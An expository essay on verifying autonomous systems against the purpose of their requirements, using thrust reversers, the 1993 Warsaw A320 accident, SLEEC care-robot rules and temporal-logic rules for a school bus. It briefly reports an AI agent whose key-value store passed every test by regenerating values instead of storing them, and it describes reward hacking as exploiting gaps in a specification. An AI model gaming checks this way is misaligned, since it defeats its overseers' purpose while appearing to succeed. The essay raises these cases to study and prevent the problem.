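# Checking that autonomous systems meet the purpose of their requirements, and what governance could demand

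## What it means to meet the purpose of a requirement

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomous systems as those that people tell what to achieve and that decide how to achieve it. They include self-driving cars, uncrewed aircraft, household robots and software agents. Before such a system goes into use, somebody writes down what it must bring about, and engineers check the system against these written statements, called requirements. The purpose of a requirement is whatever the people responsible for it want it to achieve. A system can satisfy a requirement to the letter and still defeat its purpose. Engineers met this problem long before they built anything autonomous, and one of its standard illustrations comes from ordinary airliners.

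### From "on the ground" to a switch

A thrust reverser slows an aircraft by turning part of a jet engine's airflow forwards. In *The importance of intent* (University of York, 2019), Rob Ashmore, a fellow of the British defence laboratory Dstl, starts from a single requirement: "engine thrust reversers should only be available whilst the aircraft is on the ground".

No programmer can code that sentence as it stands, because no single instrument measures whether the aircraft is "on the ground", so the designer has to use something that instruments do measure. Ashmore begins with a weight-on-wheels switch on each of the two main landing-gear struts, and counts the aircraft as on the ground when both switches give a signal. But the requirement also has to hold when equipment has failed, and under this rule a single switch that gave no signal would keep the reversers locked through every landing.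 So he also counts the aircraft as on the ground when only one switch gives a signal, if the wheel beside it is turning faster than some threshold.

Weather can also make both rules fail. In a crosswind, the pilot may land with the aircraft banked and its weight on one strut, so under the two-switch rule it counts as still flying. The alternative rule works on a dry runway, because the loaded wheel spins up. On a wet runway, the tyre may aquaplane, riding on a film of water instead of rolling, and a banked landing then satisfies neither rule. Ashmore stops there, though there are clearly more cases.

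Each repair also makes one mistake less likely and another more likely. The two-switch rule rarely unlocks the reversers in the air, but it quite easily keeps them locked on the runway. Loosening the rule makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. A designer can't tell from Ashmore's sentence how to weigh the two mistakes, but one who knows what reversers are for will want both to be rare, and the mistake in the air to be much rarer.

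### Assumptions, specification, requirement

In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the software engineer Michael Jackson explained why this translation is necessary. He defined a requirement as a condition on the environment, the part of the world where people observe and judge what the machine does. "The aircraft is on the runway" is a fact about the environment. The machine has direct access only to the few environmental facts it can sense or control, such as a switch closing or a lock opening. A specification describes only these facts, so a programmer can build to it without knowing anything about runways. A specification can therefore never guarantee the requirement by itself. Connecting switches to runways also takes assumptions about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.

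Write R for the requirement, S for the specification and M for the assumptions. The designers' task is then to establish

**M, S ⊢ R**

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who grants M and S can derive R by logic alone. Jackson, who writes E instead of M, is careful to call this an entailment and not an implication. The implication "if M and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment that somebody would have to check. With an entailment, every assumption about the world needed to derive R is already in M, where people can read it and dispute it. Pamela Zave, who developed the idea with Jackson, recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled such basic points. Their paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) set out the mature version.

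The relation helps distinguish verification from validation, two terms that people often confuse. Verification checks that a system does what its requirements or specification say, while validation checks that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the purpose. In the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) splits each into two questions.

- Verification asks whether the program, running on its computer, satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R if M holds.
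- Validation asks whether the developers have found and understood all the requirements that matter, and likewise all the relevant properties of the environment.

A computer could in principle answer both verification questions if the texts were precise enough. Validation requires judgement about what is true and what people want, and two competent engineers may disagree about it. Writers use the two terms differently. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) say in *A reference model for requirements engineering* that they teach M, S ⊢ R to their students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", but Easterbrook classes checking that step as verification.

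Easterbrook also works through a version of the reverser example that he credits to Jackson. It uses one sensor, which sends out pulses while the wheels turn. In slightly tidied form:

- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensor is pulsing.
- M, first part: the sensor pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
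- M, second part: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The proof is a chain of equivalences. Available means pulsing, pulsing means turning, and turning means moving on the runway, so available means moving on the runway, which is R. A tester could run the software through every combination of pulses and lever positions, and it would pass.

On standing water, an aircraft can move along the runway without its wheels turning, which makes the second part of M false. The sensor then sends no signal and the software keeps the reversers locked, as S requires, so S is satisfied but R is not. The program and the logic of the proof are both correct, but the proof assumes M, which is false in these conditions.

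Assumptions differ in how reliable they are, which Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates with a car's automatic handbrake. Some are laws of nature. Others are hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, or expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. "The wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway" is a hypothesis about the state of the runway, though it looks like a law of nature.

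### A reverser that never opens

The worked example strengthened Ashmore's sentence. He wrote that reversers should *only* be available on the ground, which rules out their being available in the air but does not strictly require them to be available on the ground. Easterbrook's wording has the same feature. He permits reverse thrust only while the aircraft moves along the runway and wants it "disabled at all other times", and on a strict reading the second half repeats the first. He plainly also means that reverse thrust should be available on the runway, since he treats a reverser that fails to engage after touchdown as a problem.

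The one-way sentence only limits when the reversers may be available, so it is not violated when they stay locked while the aircraft aquaplanes along the runway. Bolting the reversers shut for the life of the aircraft would also meet the requirement on every flight, since they would never be available in the air, and an inspector checking the design against the text would find no fault.

Any pilot would, because reversers provide stopping power that can be vital on short, wet or icy runways, as AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains. The requirement leaves out that need, which is the whole reason for fitting reversers, presumably because it seemed too obvious to write. The omission is also hard to fix in one go. An engineer might add "and must be available after landing", but that would not cover a rejected take-off, another use AOPA lists, in which a pilot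 abandons the take-off run at high speed and wheel brakes may not be enough.

The handbrake can go wrong in much the same way. Van Lamsweerde's requirement is that the controller release the brake when engine speed rises, which serves as a sign that the driver wants to move off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. A controller that releases the brake then meets its requirement, even though the driver may not want to move off.

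### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The textbook example is based on a real accident, in which a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and two of the 70 people on board died. The official inquiry's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing second by second. The crew had heard warnings of windshear and were flying about 20 knots faster than usual, in a strong tailwind, with the aircraft banked against a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

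On this aircraft the reversers would deploy only when both main struts were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy its lift, could also deploy when wheel speed exceeded 72 knots at both main gears. Neither condition could be met while the left gear was still off the runway. The pilots moved the reverser levers to full about five seconds before the left gear touched, but the reversers did not deploy, and the pilots had no way to override the lock. By the time the engines reached full reverse power, the aircraft had about 900 metres of runway left. It crossed the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on.

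The strut switches locked the Warsaw reversers, and wheel rotation had no part in it, contrary to the popular version. Aquaplaning did its harm later, by making the brakes less effective once they had come on.

The inquiry attributed the accident mainly to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions rather than to the logic. It found that the design of the braking systems and the limited information in the operations manual had influenced the crew's actions. In its analysis, the basic departure from a normal landing was landing too fast and too far along the runway, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing and climbed away. It calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway than was available. The aircraft had covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns, so earlier braking might well have made a difference, although brakes and tyres can do little to slow an aircraft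 while the wings still carry much of its weight.

The pilots believed the aircraft was "on the ground" during those nine seconds. The investigators called the first contact "casual" and dated full touchdown from the second, and by that standard the A320's logic was right throughout. Jackson argued that every basic term in a requirement needs an explicit rule for recognising the thing it names, and that even a careful rule will meet hard cases like this one. He points to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators thought a control-panel light showed whether a valve was shut, but it showed only whether current was flowing to the magnet that worked the valve. In roughly the same way, a strut switch gives only indirect evidence that an aircraft is "on the ground".

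Whatever the right definition, the commission recommended that the manufacturer study ways for crews to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the conditions in the logic. The requirement "only on the ground" had never included an emergency exception.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software written by AI agents, names the two kinds of failure. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirement and its purpose. It arises when the text omits, distorts or contradicts something that the responsible people want, and it can also arise later if they change their minds and the text isn't updated. The *model gap* is the difference between the environment assumptions and the real world. The permanently bolted reverser is a pure requirement gap, because the design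 is useless even if every assumption about wheels and runways is true. The aquaplaning wheel, under the two-way R, is a pure model gap.

The qualification "under the two-way R" matters because the type of gap depends on how R is worded. The same wet landing, with the same software, locked reversers and outcome for the passengers, is a model gap if R required the reversers to be available on the runway, and a requirement gap if R only forbade their availability elsewhere. An investigator who wants to assign a failure to one gap or the other therefore needs the exact wording of R and a written M, and many projects have never written M down. Krentsel and colleagues note that the assumptions are sometimes only implicit in how a test treats the world.

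Closing one gap does not generally close the other. If an engineer replaces the wheel sensor with a radar that measures height above the runway to the centimetre, M becomes far more trustworthy, but R still doesn't require the reversers to open. If the engineer instead adds the missing requirement for availability, R includes what pilots need, but wheels still fail to spin on water, so M is no more trustworthy than before.

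Both gaps differ from the simplest kind of failure, in which a system violates its specification. If the wheel sensor is pulsing and a software fault keeps the reversers locked, the machine does not satisfy S. At the start of his paper, Jackson similarly distinguishes the failures of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which he attributes to fairly straightforward programming errors, from cases in which hardware and software behave as specified but the results are still not what anyone intended.

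Krentsel and colleagues describe an *evaluation gap*, in which the check passes a program that violates its requirements under conditions the assumptions already allow, commonly because the tests never tried those conditions. Better tests narrow this gap, and for a fixed R and M a sound mathematical proof closes it. The researchers argue that no such certificate is generally possible for the other two gaps in an open and changing world. A test report therefore gives evidence about only one link of the chain. Ten thousand more simulated landings with correct wheel pulses would have raised confidence in S, but would have revealed nothing about water on the runway unless someone had already thought to simulate it.

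### What autonomy changes

An airliner's landing gear is an easy case. The machine has one decision to make, runways resemble one another, and engineers can list the relevant physics even if they get an item wrong. Leahy and colleagues, writing for a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, do not count an assembly-line robot as autonomous even when it runs without supervision, because its surroundings are so strictly controlled that its makers can predict everything it does. An autonomous system has to work in surroundings that nobody controls. Its designers may not know which facts belong in M. It may operate in places they did not anticipate, and those places may change, including as a result of the system's own work.

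Autonomy also adds to the requirements themselves. Leahy and colleagues observe that we expect human decision-makers to do what is reasonable, which is very hard to write out as a set of requirements. A car among pedestrians or a robot in a sickroom must also follow the law and ordinary manners. Engineers used to settle much of this at design time, but now they have to put it in some explicit form that the machine can use in its own decisions. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but the reverser example supports it on a small scale, since a one-sentence requirement for a single mechanism left out what mattered most.

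Machine learning changes S. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle which sees a pedestrian should stop at least ten feet away. Traditionally, somebody would break "pedestrian" down into signals that the sensors can report, as Ashmore did with "on the ground". With a learned component, developers train the system on examples instead of writing that description. Ashmore counts this as a real advantage, because it works where people can gather examples of good behaviour but cannot define it. However, developers no longer automatically go through the laborious step at which an engineer might have stopped to ask about crosswinds. They rely instead on the assumption that the examples resemble the world closely enough, which is much harder to inspect than a statement about wheels.

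His remedy is to keep asking what the requirement is for, use the answer to list the conditions and equipment failures that matter, and then ask how the training data represent each one and how the verification addresses it. He concedes that the answers may be hard to get, because data on some failures are difficult or even unethical to collect. He offers the method as a disciplined way of thinking and does not report testing it.

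The remaining change concerns people. No engineer given Ashmore's sentence would deliver a reverser that never opens, because engineers read requirements in light of what they know about aircraft. Krentsel and colleagues argue that human developers routinely use experience and common sense to fill such gaps in R and M. AI agents also have broad knowledge, but nobody can count on them to recover and apply what the text leaves out. An automated search for the cheapest design that passes the check might produce the bolted reverser. Exploiting an omission in this way is known as reward hacking.

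Operators also fill gaps in requirements after the design is finished, though the Warsaw landing is mixed evidence for this. The two experienced captains in the cockpit wanted reverse thrust, but the logic prevented them from using it. They had also wrongly concluded from the touch of one wheel that both were down, and they continued a landing that they should have abandoned. Having an operator therefore doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice what the requirement omits. Without an operator, though, anything the captains could have contributed, including the decision to go around, has to be built into the machine before it takes off.

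## Why a written requirement leaves part of its purpose out

An engineer who notices that a bolted-shut reverser would pass inspection can add the missing condition to the requirement, but it is much harder to show that no other conditions are missing.

Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent asked to speed one up made it about six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test. But the benchmark's values were predictable, so the new program kept only a starting number and regenerated the values when they were requested, instead of storing them. The requirements did not state that a store must keep what its users put in. The researchers remark that few people would think to write this down, and that they had not done so themselves.

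### Omission, ambiguity, conflict and change

The store's requirements failed by omission. Krentsel and colleagues also trace the requirement gap to ambiguity, conflict and change.

Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) discuss an ambiguous rule from the British Highway Code in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. Rule 163 tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Two careful drivers may disagree about whether a manoeuvre cuts in, and a program needs a more definite criterion than either could give. Driving instructors deal with this ambiguity by spending much of their time on special cases, and much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules in the same way.

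Two requirements conflict when each is reasonable but they cannot always both be met. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a service that must answer within a strict time limit and encrypt every request. If encryption takes too long, the written requirements don't specify which one should take priority.

A written requirement can stop fully serving its purpose when conditions change. Nancy Leveson's *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* reproduces parts of the specification for TCAS II, the system on airliners that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. One requirement is that it work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The engineers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. If traffic does exceed it, the requirement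 no longer protects everyone it was meant to protect, even though its wording and purpose haven't changed.

### Why nobody can certify the gap closed

Certifying that a requirement R captures its purpose means showing that, in every situation that matters, R permits exactly the behaviours the responsible people would accept. The direct way to show this would be to have those people judge every possible behaviour, which Krentsel and colleagues argue is not feasible for three reasons.

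- Purposes are partly tacit. People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement, and what seems obvious stays unwritten until a system violates it.
- People refine their purposes when they see behaviour. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has processed its first four-figure refund.
- Nobody can judge every execution. Even listing them would take a complete description of every condition that could matter, which amounts to a set of environment assumptions M with nothing left out. Certifying the requirement gap closed would therefore mean closing the model gap too.

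This is an argument, not a theorem, and its conclusion is only that the available evidence could not prove that a requirement captures its purpose perfectly. A requirement might still do so. The argument also does not indicate how large the gap is for any particular system.

The standard of proof is also stricter than a cautious designer needs. "Exactly" means that R must permit everything acceptable and forbid everything unacceptable, but many designers would be satisfied with an R that only did the latter. A designer might limit the refund agent to amounts under $100, a kind of case that people have already judged thousands of times. This would help a good deal, but small refunds can still differ in ways that nobody has considered, such as being the fortieth to the same customer in a week.

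Krentsel and colleagues accept that the argument no longer applies when the limits are tight enough, as with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and discards any overflow. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and arithmetic fixes the right answer for each, so both gaps can be certified closed. This works only because the designers have decided to care about nothing except the sum. If anyone also cares about speed, power consumption or behaviour in the heat, R and M need extending and may have new gaps.

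Makers of automated vehicles set limits of this kind through the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most driving systems that companies are considering using depend on a carefully drawn domain to make specification tractable. Keeping a car to dry motorways in daylight removes snow and cyclists, so people have far fewer situations to judge. However, "cut in" is no clearer on a dry motorway than on a wet one. There are still other drivers, and under the Highway Code, motorists should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Nobody can turn that into a specification without assuming something about how the other driver will behave. A narrow domain therefore weakens the third reason considerably but hardly affects the first two, because people still want the same things from the car in the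 situations that remain.

Formal mathematics shows that the two kinds of limit are separate. Inside a proof system, the rules define the whole relevant world, so the model gap almost disappears. But a mathematician can still translate an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement and then prove that statement correctly.

### Why a learned predictor does not help

People who can't state a rule can still judge cases, so a program could be trained on their judgements to predict the rest. Krentsel and colleagues argue that such a program may match every past judgement and still go wrong on new cases, because different predictors can fit the same judgements.

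The refund agent shows why. Suppose people have approved thousands of refunds, all below $100. These data fit the rules "approve every refund" and "approve refunds below $100" equally well. The rules give different results for a four-figure refund, which is where somebody needs the answer. More data on small refunds would not help to choose between the two rules.

Tests on fresh cases would show how often the predictor is right on similar cases, and for many uses that may be enough evidence. But the result is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that the predictor is right in every case. It also becomes less useful when people change their minds, because the predictor learned from their earlier views.

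The alternative is to write the predictor's rules by hand. Whoever writes them would have to specify how people apply tacit knowledge, handle unfamiliar cases and revise their views. Krentsel and colleagues describe this as building a "human simulator" and regard it as an open problem. In practice, therefore, engineers can only try to narrow the gap, and they have several methods for writing down more of the purpose.

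### Writing the reason beside the requirement

Leveson developed the intent specification in response to a common complaint that engineering documents record what the designers decided but not why. The method arranges the documentation in seven levels.

- Level 0 holds the project's management and safety plans.
- Level 1 holds the system's purpose: goals, high-level requirements, constraints, assumptions about the environment, hazards and known limitations.
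- Level 2 holds the physical and engineering principles behind the design.
- Level 3 holds the architecture, with a precise account of what each component does.
- Levels 4 and 5 hold the detailed design and its physical form, including the software code.
- Level 6 holds what operators need, such as manuals, audit procedures and error reports.

Links connect the levels, so an engineer can follow a line of code up to the goal it serves, or a hazard down to the feature that controls it. Each level also includes the reasons for the decisions made there.

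Requirement 1.18 for TCAS shows why it is useful to record the assumptions behind a requirement. The system must protect any two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The specification lists these numbers alongside the assumption that produced them, that one airliner flies at up to 600 knots and climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute. If faster airliners appear, an engineer can see that the figures need revising. Leveson warns that without the recorded assumption, such numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

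She also insists on separating goals from constraints. TCAS must not interfere with ground-based air traffic control, but this is a constraint. If it were the goal, the best way to achieve it would be not to build TCAS. "Reversers only on the ground" is also a constraint. An engineer who had to record it as one would presumably look for the goal it belonged with and find that none had been written down.

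But an intent specification can only preserve reasons that somebody has thought of. Leveson herself says that the information in it is commonly found in detailed specifications, and that only the arrangement differs. It helps more with managing change than with preventing omissions.

### Asking what could defeat a goal

Van Lamsweerde, whose handbrake example came up earlier, developed a method that searches for omissions more actively. It starts with a goal and asks how to achieve it. The answers are smaller goals, and the engineers keep dividing them until a single component or person can take responsibility for each. A goal assigned to the software becomes a requirement, and one assigned to a pilot or a driver becomes an expectation about the environment. At every division the smaller goals have to be sufficient for the larger one. If G is the larger goal, G₁ to Gₙ are the smaller ones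 and D stands for known facts about the domain, the engineers must be able to show that

**G₁, …, Gₙ, D ⊢ G**

This test would expose the bolted reverser, but only if somebody had first written down G. Suppose that G is "the aircraft stops before the end of a short, wet runway", and that D includes the fact that brakes alone are not enough there. "Reversers are available only on the ground" does not imply that the aircraft stops, so a smaller goal must be missing. The obvious candidate is that the reversers are available after touchdown.

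Obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde worked out with Emmanuel Letier, then takes each goal or expectation and looks for ways it could fail. An obstacle O is a condition that would defeat the goal (O, D ⊢ not G) and that the known facts do not rule out. In the reverser example, one expectation is that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Its negation is an aircraft moving on the runway with its wheels not turning. A film of water or locked brakes could cause this. The team can then try to prevent the obstacle, choose a different sensor, limit the damage or settle for a weaker goal.

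A list of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. But the engineers can judge completeness only against D, which contains only what they believe. If they have recorded as a fact that a moving aircraft has turning wheels, the analysis rules out aquaplaning before anyone considers it.

### A norm with two exceptions

A care robot also has to respect privacy, the law and good manners, which are hard to state as goals for an engineer to divide up. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose a way to turn such norms into rules. They call them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The process has five stages:

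1. List the principles that matter where the robot will work.
2. Match each principle to something the robot can do, and write simple rules.
3. Ask the people concerned what could go wrong with each rule.
4. Identify conflicts between principles, and resolve them where possible.
5. Add exceptions to the rule, then return to stage 3 with the new version.

Their example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. It has cameras, understands speech and can open and close the curtains. One of the principles is respect for the user's autonomy, which in practice includes following instructions. The simple rule is therefore that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

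In the first round, somebody points out that the user may be undressed, so following the instruction to open the curtains would respect their autonomy but expose them to the street, violating their privacy. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) adds an exception to the rule, so that the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why.

In the second round, the same paper adds a further exception to the new version. The robot now opens the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed, because a refusal could make matters worse.

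Even this short rule is easy to mistranslate into logic. One standard reading treats "unless" as "or", so that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" becomes "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed". Write p for "the robot opens the curtains", q for "the user is undressed" and r for "the user is highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* notes that the chain with two exceptions could then mean either p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent. The first formula lets the robot keep the curtains closed if either exception applies, while the second lets it do so only if both apply, so it would have to open them when the user is undressed but calm. Both formulas also let the robot keep the curtains closed when the user is undressed and highly distressed, which is the case the second exception was meant to cover. The paper avoids the problem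 by spelling out what the robot must do under each exception.

The finished rule captures more of the purpose than the simple one, but it also requires the robot to make two new judgements from its sensors, whether the user is "undressed" and whether they are "highly distressed". Townsend and colleagues envisage learned components that detect distress in speech and facial expressions. The rule therefore depends on how the robot detects distress, just as the reverser's rule depended on how the aircraft detected that it was "on the ground". The rule also makes no allowance for a calm, undressed user who lives miles from the nearest neighbour and wants daylight.

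A third round could deal with that user, and a fourth with somebody else. Townsend and colleagues accept that the work can never be complete, because a rule that covered every circumstance would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They reach much the same conclusion from moral philosophy as Krentsel and colleagues do from software. Townsend and colleagues end their process when nobody raises a further concern, so the stopping point depends a great deal on who takes part.

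### What automated checks find

A robot may have dozens of these rules, and an exception that fixes one may contradict another. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that translates a set of rules into formal logic and searches for five kinds of problem. They tried it on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a drone that detects tree diseases and a system that monitors drivers' attention. The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand. The definitions in the table follow *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a later paper on the tool.

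| Problem | Meaning | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to an unavoidable violation in some situations | 20 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would allow no new behaviour | 8 |
| Restrictiveness | The rules make a desired behaviour impossible | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow an undesired behaviour | 38 |

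These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The analysis took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

In one situational conflict, one rule requires the robot to keep a patient company after a fall, and another forbids this once the robot has called for support. Each rule looks sensible alone, and they conflict only if the robot calls for support when the patient falls. Such conflicts are hard to find by reading the rules. Each of the 20 conflicts involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts about the surroundings that the robot could measure. Some earlier tools compared rules only in pairs, so they could miss a conflict among three rules.

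Both cases of restrictiveness came from the driver-monitoring system, whose rules prevented it from achieving two of its main purposes. An automated check caught the same sort of mistake as the bolted reverser because somebody had written down the purposes for the tool to test.

Insufficiency was the most common problem, appearing in all nine systems, and the closest to omission. But the tool cannot find an omission unaided. People first describe a behaviour that worries them, and the tool then searches for a sequence of events in which it happens without breaking any rule. Participants dismissed six of the warnings as spurious and had to discuss some of the others, such as whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors that track their health. This is a small example of people working out what they want by looking at behaviour. The participants most often fixed a problem by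 adding a rule (60% of repairs) or refining one (23%).

The study had no control group, and its co-authors built all nine case studies, though they kept those who wrote the rules apart from those who developed the tool. The tool also misses some kinds of situational conflict. Leveson expects expert reviewers to find most of the safety-related errors in a specification, and automated tools to find fewer. The absence of vacuous conflicts after a manual review fits her view, but the same reviewers missed 20 situational conflicts, which suggests that the tools are still worth running.

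Passing every check does not make the rules adequate for the robot's whole purpose. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes SLEEC rules as governing how a system responds to particular circumstances, not its overall objectives, so those objectives have to come from elsewhere.

### Whose purpose counts

So far this section has assumed that a requirement has a single purpose, as if the people behind it agreed. Krentsel and colleagues get a single purpose by defining stakeholders as the people with authority to judge the system's behaviour, settle trade-offs and revise the requirements. These may be users or delegates such as product managers. Pedestrians are represented in this group only if someone with authority, perhaps a safety reviewer, speaks for them. A car could therefore have no requirement gap in this sense and still treat pedestrians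 in ways they would object to. The definition is useful once people have settled who has authority, but they have to settle that by other means.

Leveson wants the customer and other stakeholders to agree, before design begins, on which losses count as accidents. They may also rank the losses so that engineers know which goal gives way when goals conflict. The TCAS specification similarly ranks cockpit warnings, with windshear first, then the ground, then other aircraft. Leveson says there is no right or wrong list of hazards, "only an agreement by all involved", so the list depends on who is involved. Some interests have no representative. In a study of spacecraft designs for NASA, the team at first counted damage to the environment of Earth and other planets among the possible losses. The project managers then removed it from the analysis and required compliance with NASA's planetary protection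 standards instead. Those standards covered interests that had no representative, which is roughly how a regulator protects bystanders.

Van Lamsweerde's method treats a disagreement as two goals that cannot both hold under a particular condition. Engineers look for that condition, then try to avoid it or weaken one of the goals. This can narrow a dispute about principles to a question about one situation, but it doesn't settle whose goal to weaken.

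Townsend and colleagues consult more widely than the others, including users, carers, advocacy groups, lawyers and members of the public. They deliberately do not rank the principles in general, so the ranking happens within each rule. The first curtain exception puts the user's privacy above the user's instruction, and the second puts relief from distress above privacy. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case where different people's interests can diverge. One rule requires the robot to notify a caregiver, and another blocks the message to protect the user's autonomy and privacy. An automated check can find this conflict, but people have to resolve it.

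The people consulted may not reach agreement. Townsend and colleagues value discussion because it makes the result legitimate, but they warn that it can reveal deeper disagreement than anyone expected. Where agreement is impossible, they want the developers to identify the conflict and adopt a policy for proceeding. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) allows for a more drastic result: if no stable combination of rules and capabilities emerges, the developers should conclude that a compliant agent is not feasible. If they do proceed, whatever the robot does when the user speaks will favour someone.

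Consulting widely is also harder than recommending it. The eight people who wrote and judged the rules in Feng and colleagues' study were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. The list includes no patient, though the group considered whether patients should be able to disconnect their own sensors.

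## Turning requirements into logic and asking people whether the logic is right

The tool that found 20 conflicts among the robots' rules worked on logical formulas, not English sentences. A formula has one meaning, so a computer can search for every way of breaking it. But the formula is harder to read than the sentence it came from, and somebody still has to judge whether it captures the sentence's purpose.

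### A car and a school bus

Suppose a driverless car must stop for a school bus whose stop signal is extended. The purpose is to let children cross the road safely. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses on real roads.

Ordinary logic has no notion of before and after. Temporal logic adds it with a few operators, which Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, introduce for robots and vehicles:

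- G x ("always"): x holds now and at every later moment.
- F x ("eventually"): x holds now or at some later moment. F≤3 x adds a deadline of three seconds.
- X x ("next"): x holds at the next step.
- x U y ("until"): y holds at some point, and x holds at every moment before that.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a series of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles continuous time and measured quantities such as speed, so its deadlines can be in seconds.

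Let b mean that the bus's stop signal is out, v that the car is stationary and p that the car is passing the bus. An engineer might start with a stopping rule:

**G(b → F≤3 v)**

In English, whenever the signal is out, the car is stationary within three seconds. Formulas like this, in which a trigger always leads to a response, are very common.

The loophole is that v only has to be true for an instant. Suppose the car stops two seconds after the signal comes out, then alternates between rolling forward for two seconds and stopping for a moment. While the signal is out, the car is never more than three seconds from being stationary, so it satisfies the formula even though it creeps past the whole bus.

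The car has to keep stopping only because b stays true while the signal is out. Another engineer might define b as true only at the instant the signal comes out. A single brief stop would then be enough, and the car could pass at full speed while children were crossing.

One repair is to make the car stay where it is (¬ means "not"):

**G(b → F≤3 (v U ¬b))**

Now the car must become stationary within three seconds and stay stationary until the signal is no longer out. But U also requires the signal to go in eventually. If the signal jams while it is out, the car violates the formula even if it waits behind the bus forever. A weaker "until" operator, written W, removes this requirement, but the engineer has to know to use it.

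The engineer could instead write a passing rule, "never pass while the signal is out":

**G ¬(b ∧ p)**

This forbids creeping past. But a car that is already alongside when the signal appears also violates it, because b and p are both true before the car can react. If a bus may put its signal out at any time, the only sure way to obey the rule is never to pass a school bus, even one parked for the night. An automated search for a controller that satisfies the formula could produce one that does this, much like the reverser that never opens.

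A narrower rule forbids the car only to *start* passing:

**G((b ∧ ¬p) → X ¬p)**

If the signal is out and the car is not passing the bus, then it is not passing at the next step either. This rule lets a car already alongside finish passing. That may be safest if the car is nearly past the bus, but if its front bumper has only just drawn level, stopping may be safer. The English sentence doesn't specify what the car should do in each case, and deciding requires someone who knows how children get off a bus.

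### What a proof then guarantees

Once the formula exists, engineers can give it to a model checker along with a model of the car and its surroundings. A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the formula holds in every possible run or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks it. Ordinary tests can produce counterexamples too, but they sample only some of the runs, so they can't give the confirmation. (Researchers also use model checkers on the programs with which software agents make decisions, a subject for a later section.)

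Sogokon and colleagues point out that the result depends critically on a faithful model, which is the model gap, and on a formula that matches the intended meaning of the English. In the earlier notation, the proof establishes M, S ⊢ φ, where φ is the formula, but the engineers wanted M, S ⊢ R. If φ is the original stopping rule, the proof is correct, but the car may still creep past the bus.

### Restricted English and a robot arm

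Using software to translate requirements into logic can avoid some mistakes. NASA's FRET accepts requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English whose sentences have fixed meanings about time, and generates the temporal logic from them. Engineers don't write operators such as G and U by hand, so they can't leave one out by accident.

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes how researchers applied FRET to a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. The arm has to find a good place to grip a spent rocket motor, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision. Development was almost complete when the researchers began, so they were checking an existing design. They wrote 20 requirements, including ones on the quality of the camera's three-dimensional data, the choice of grasping point, the place of contact and the force applied.

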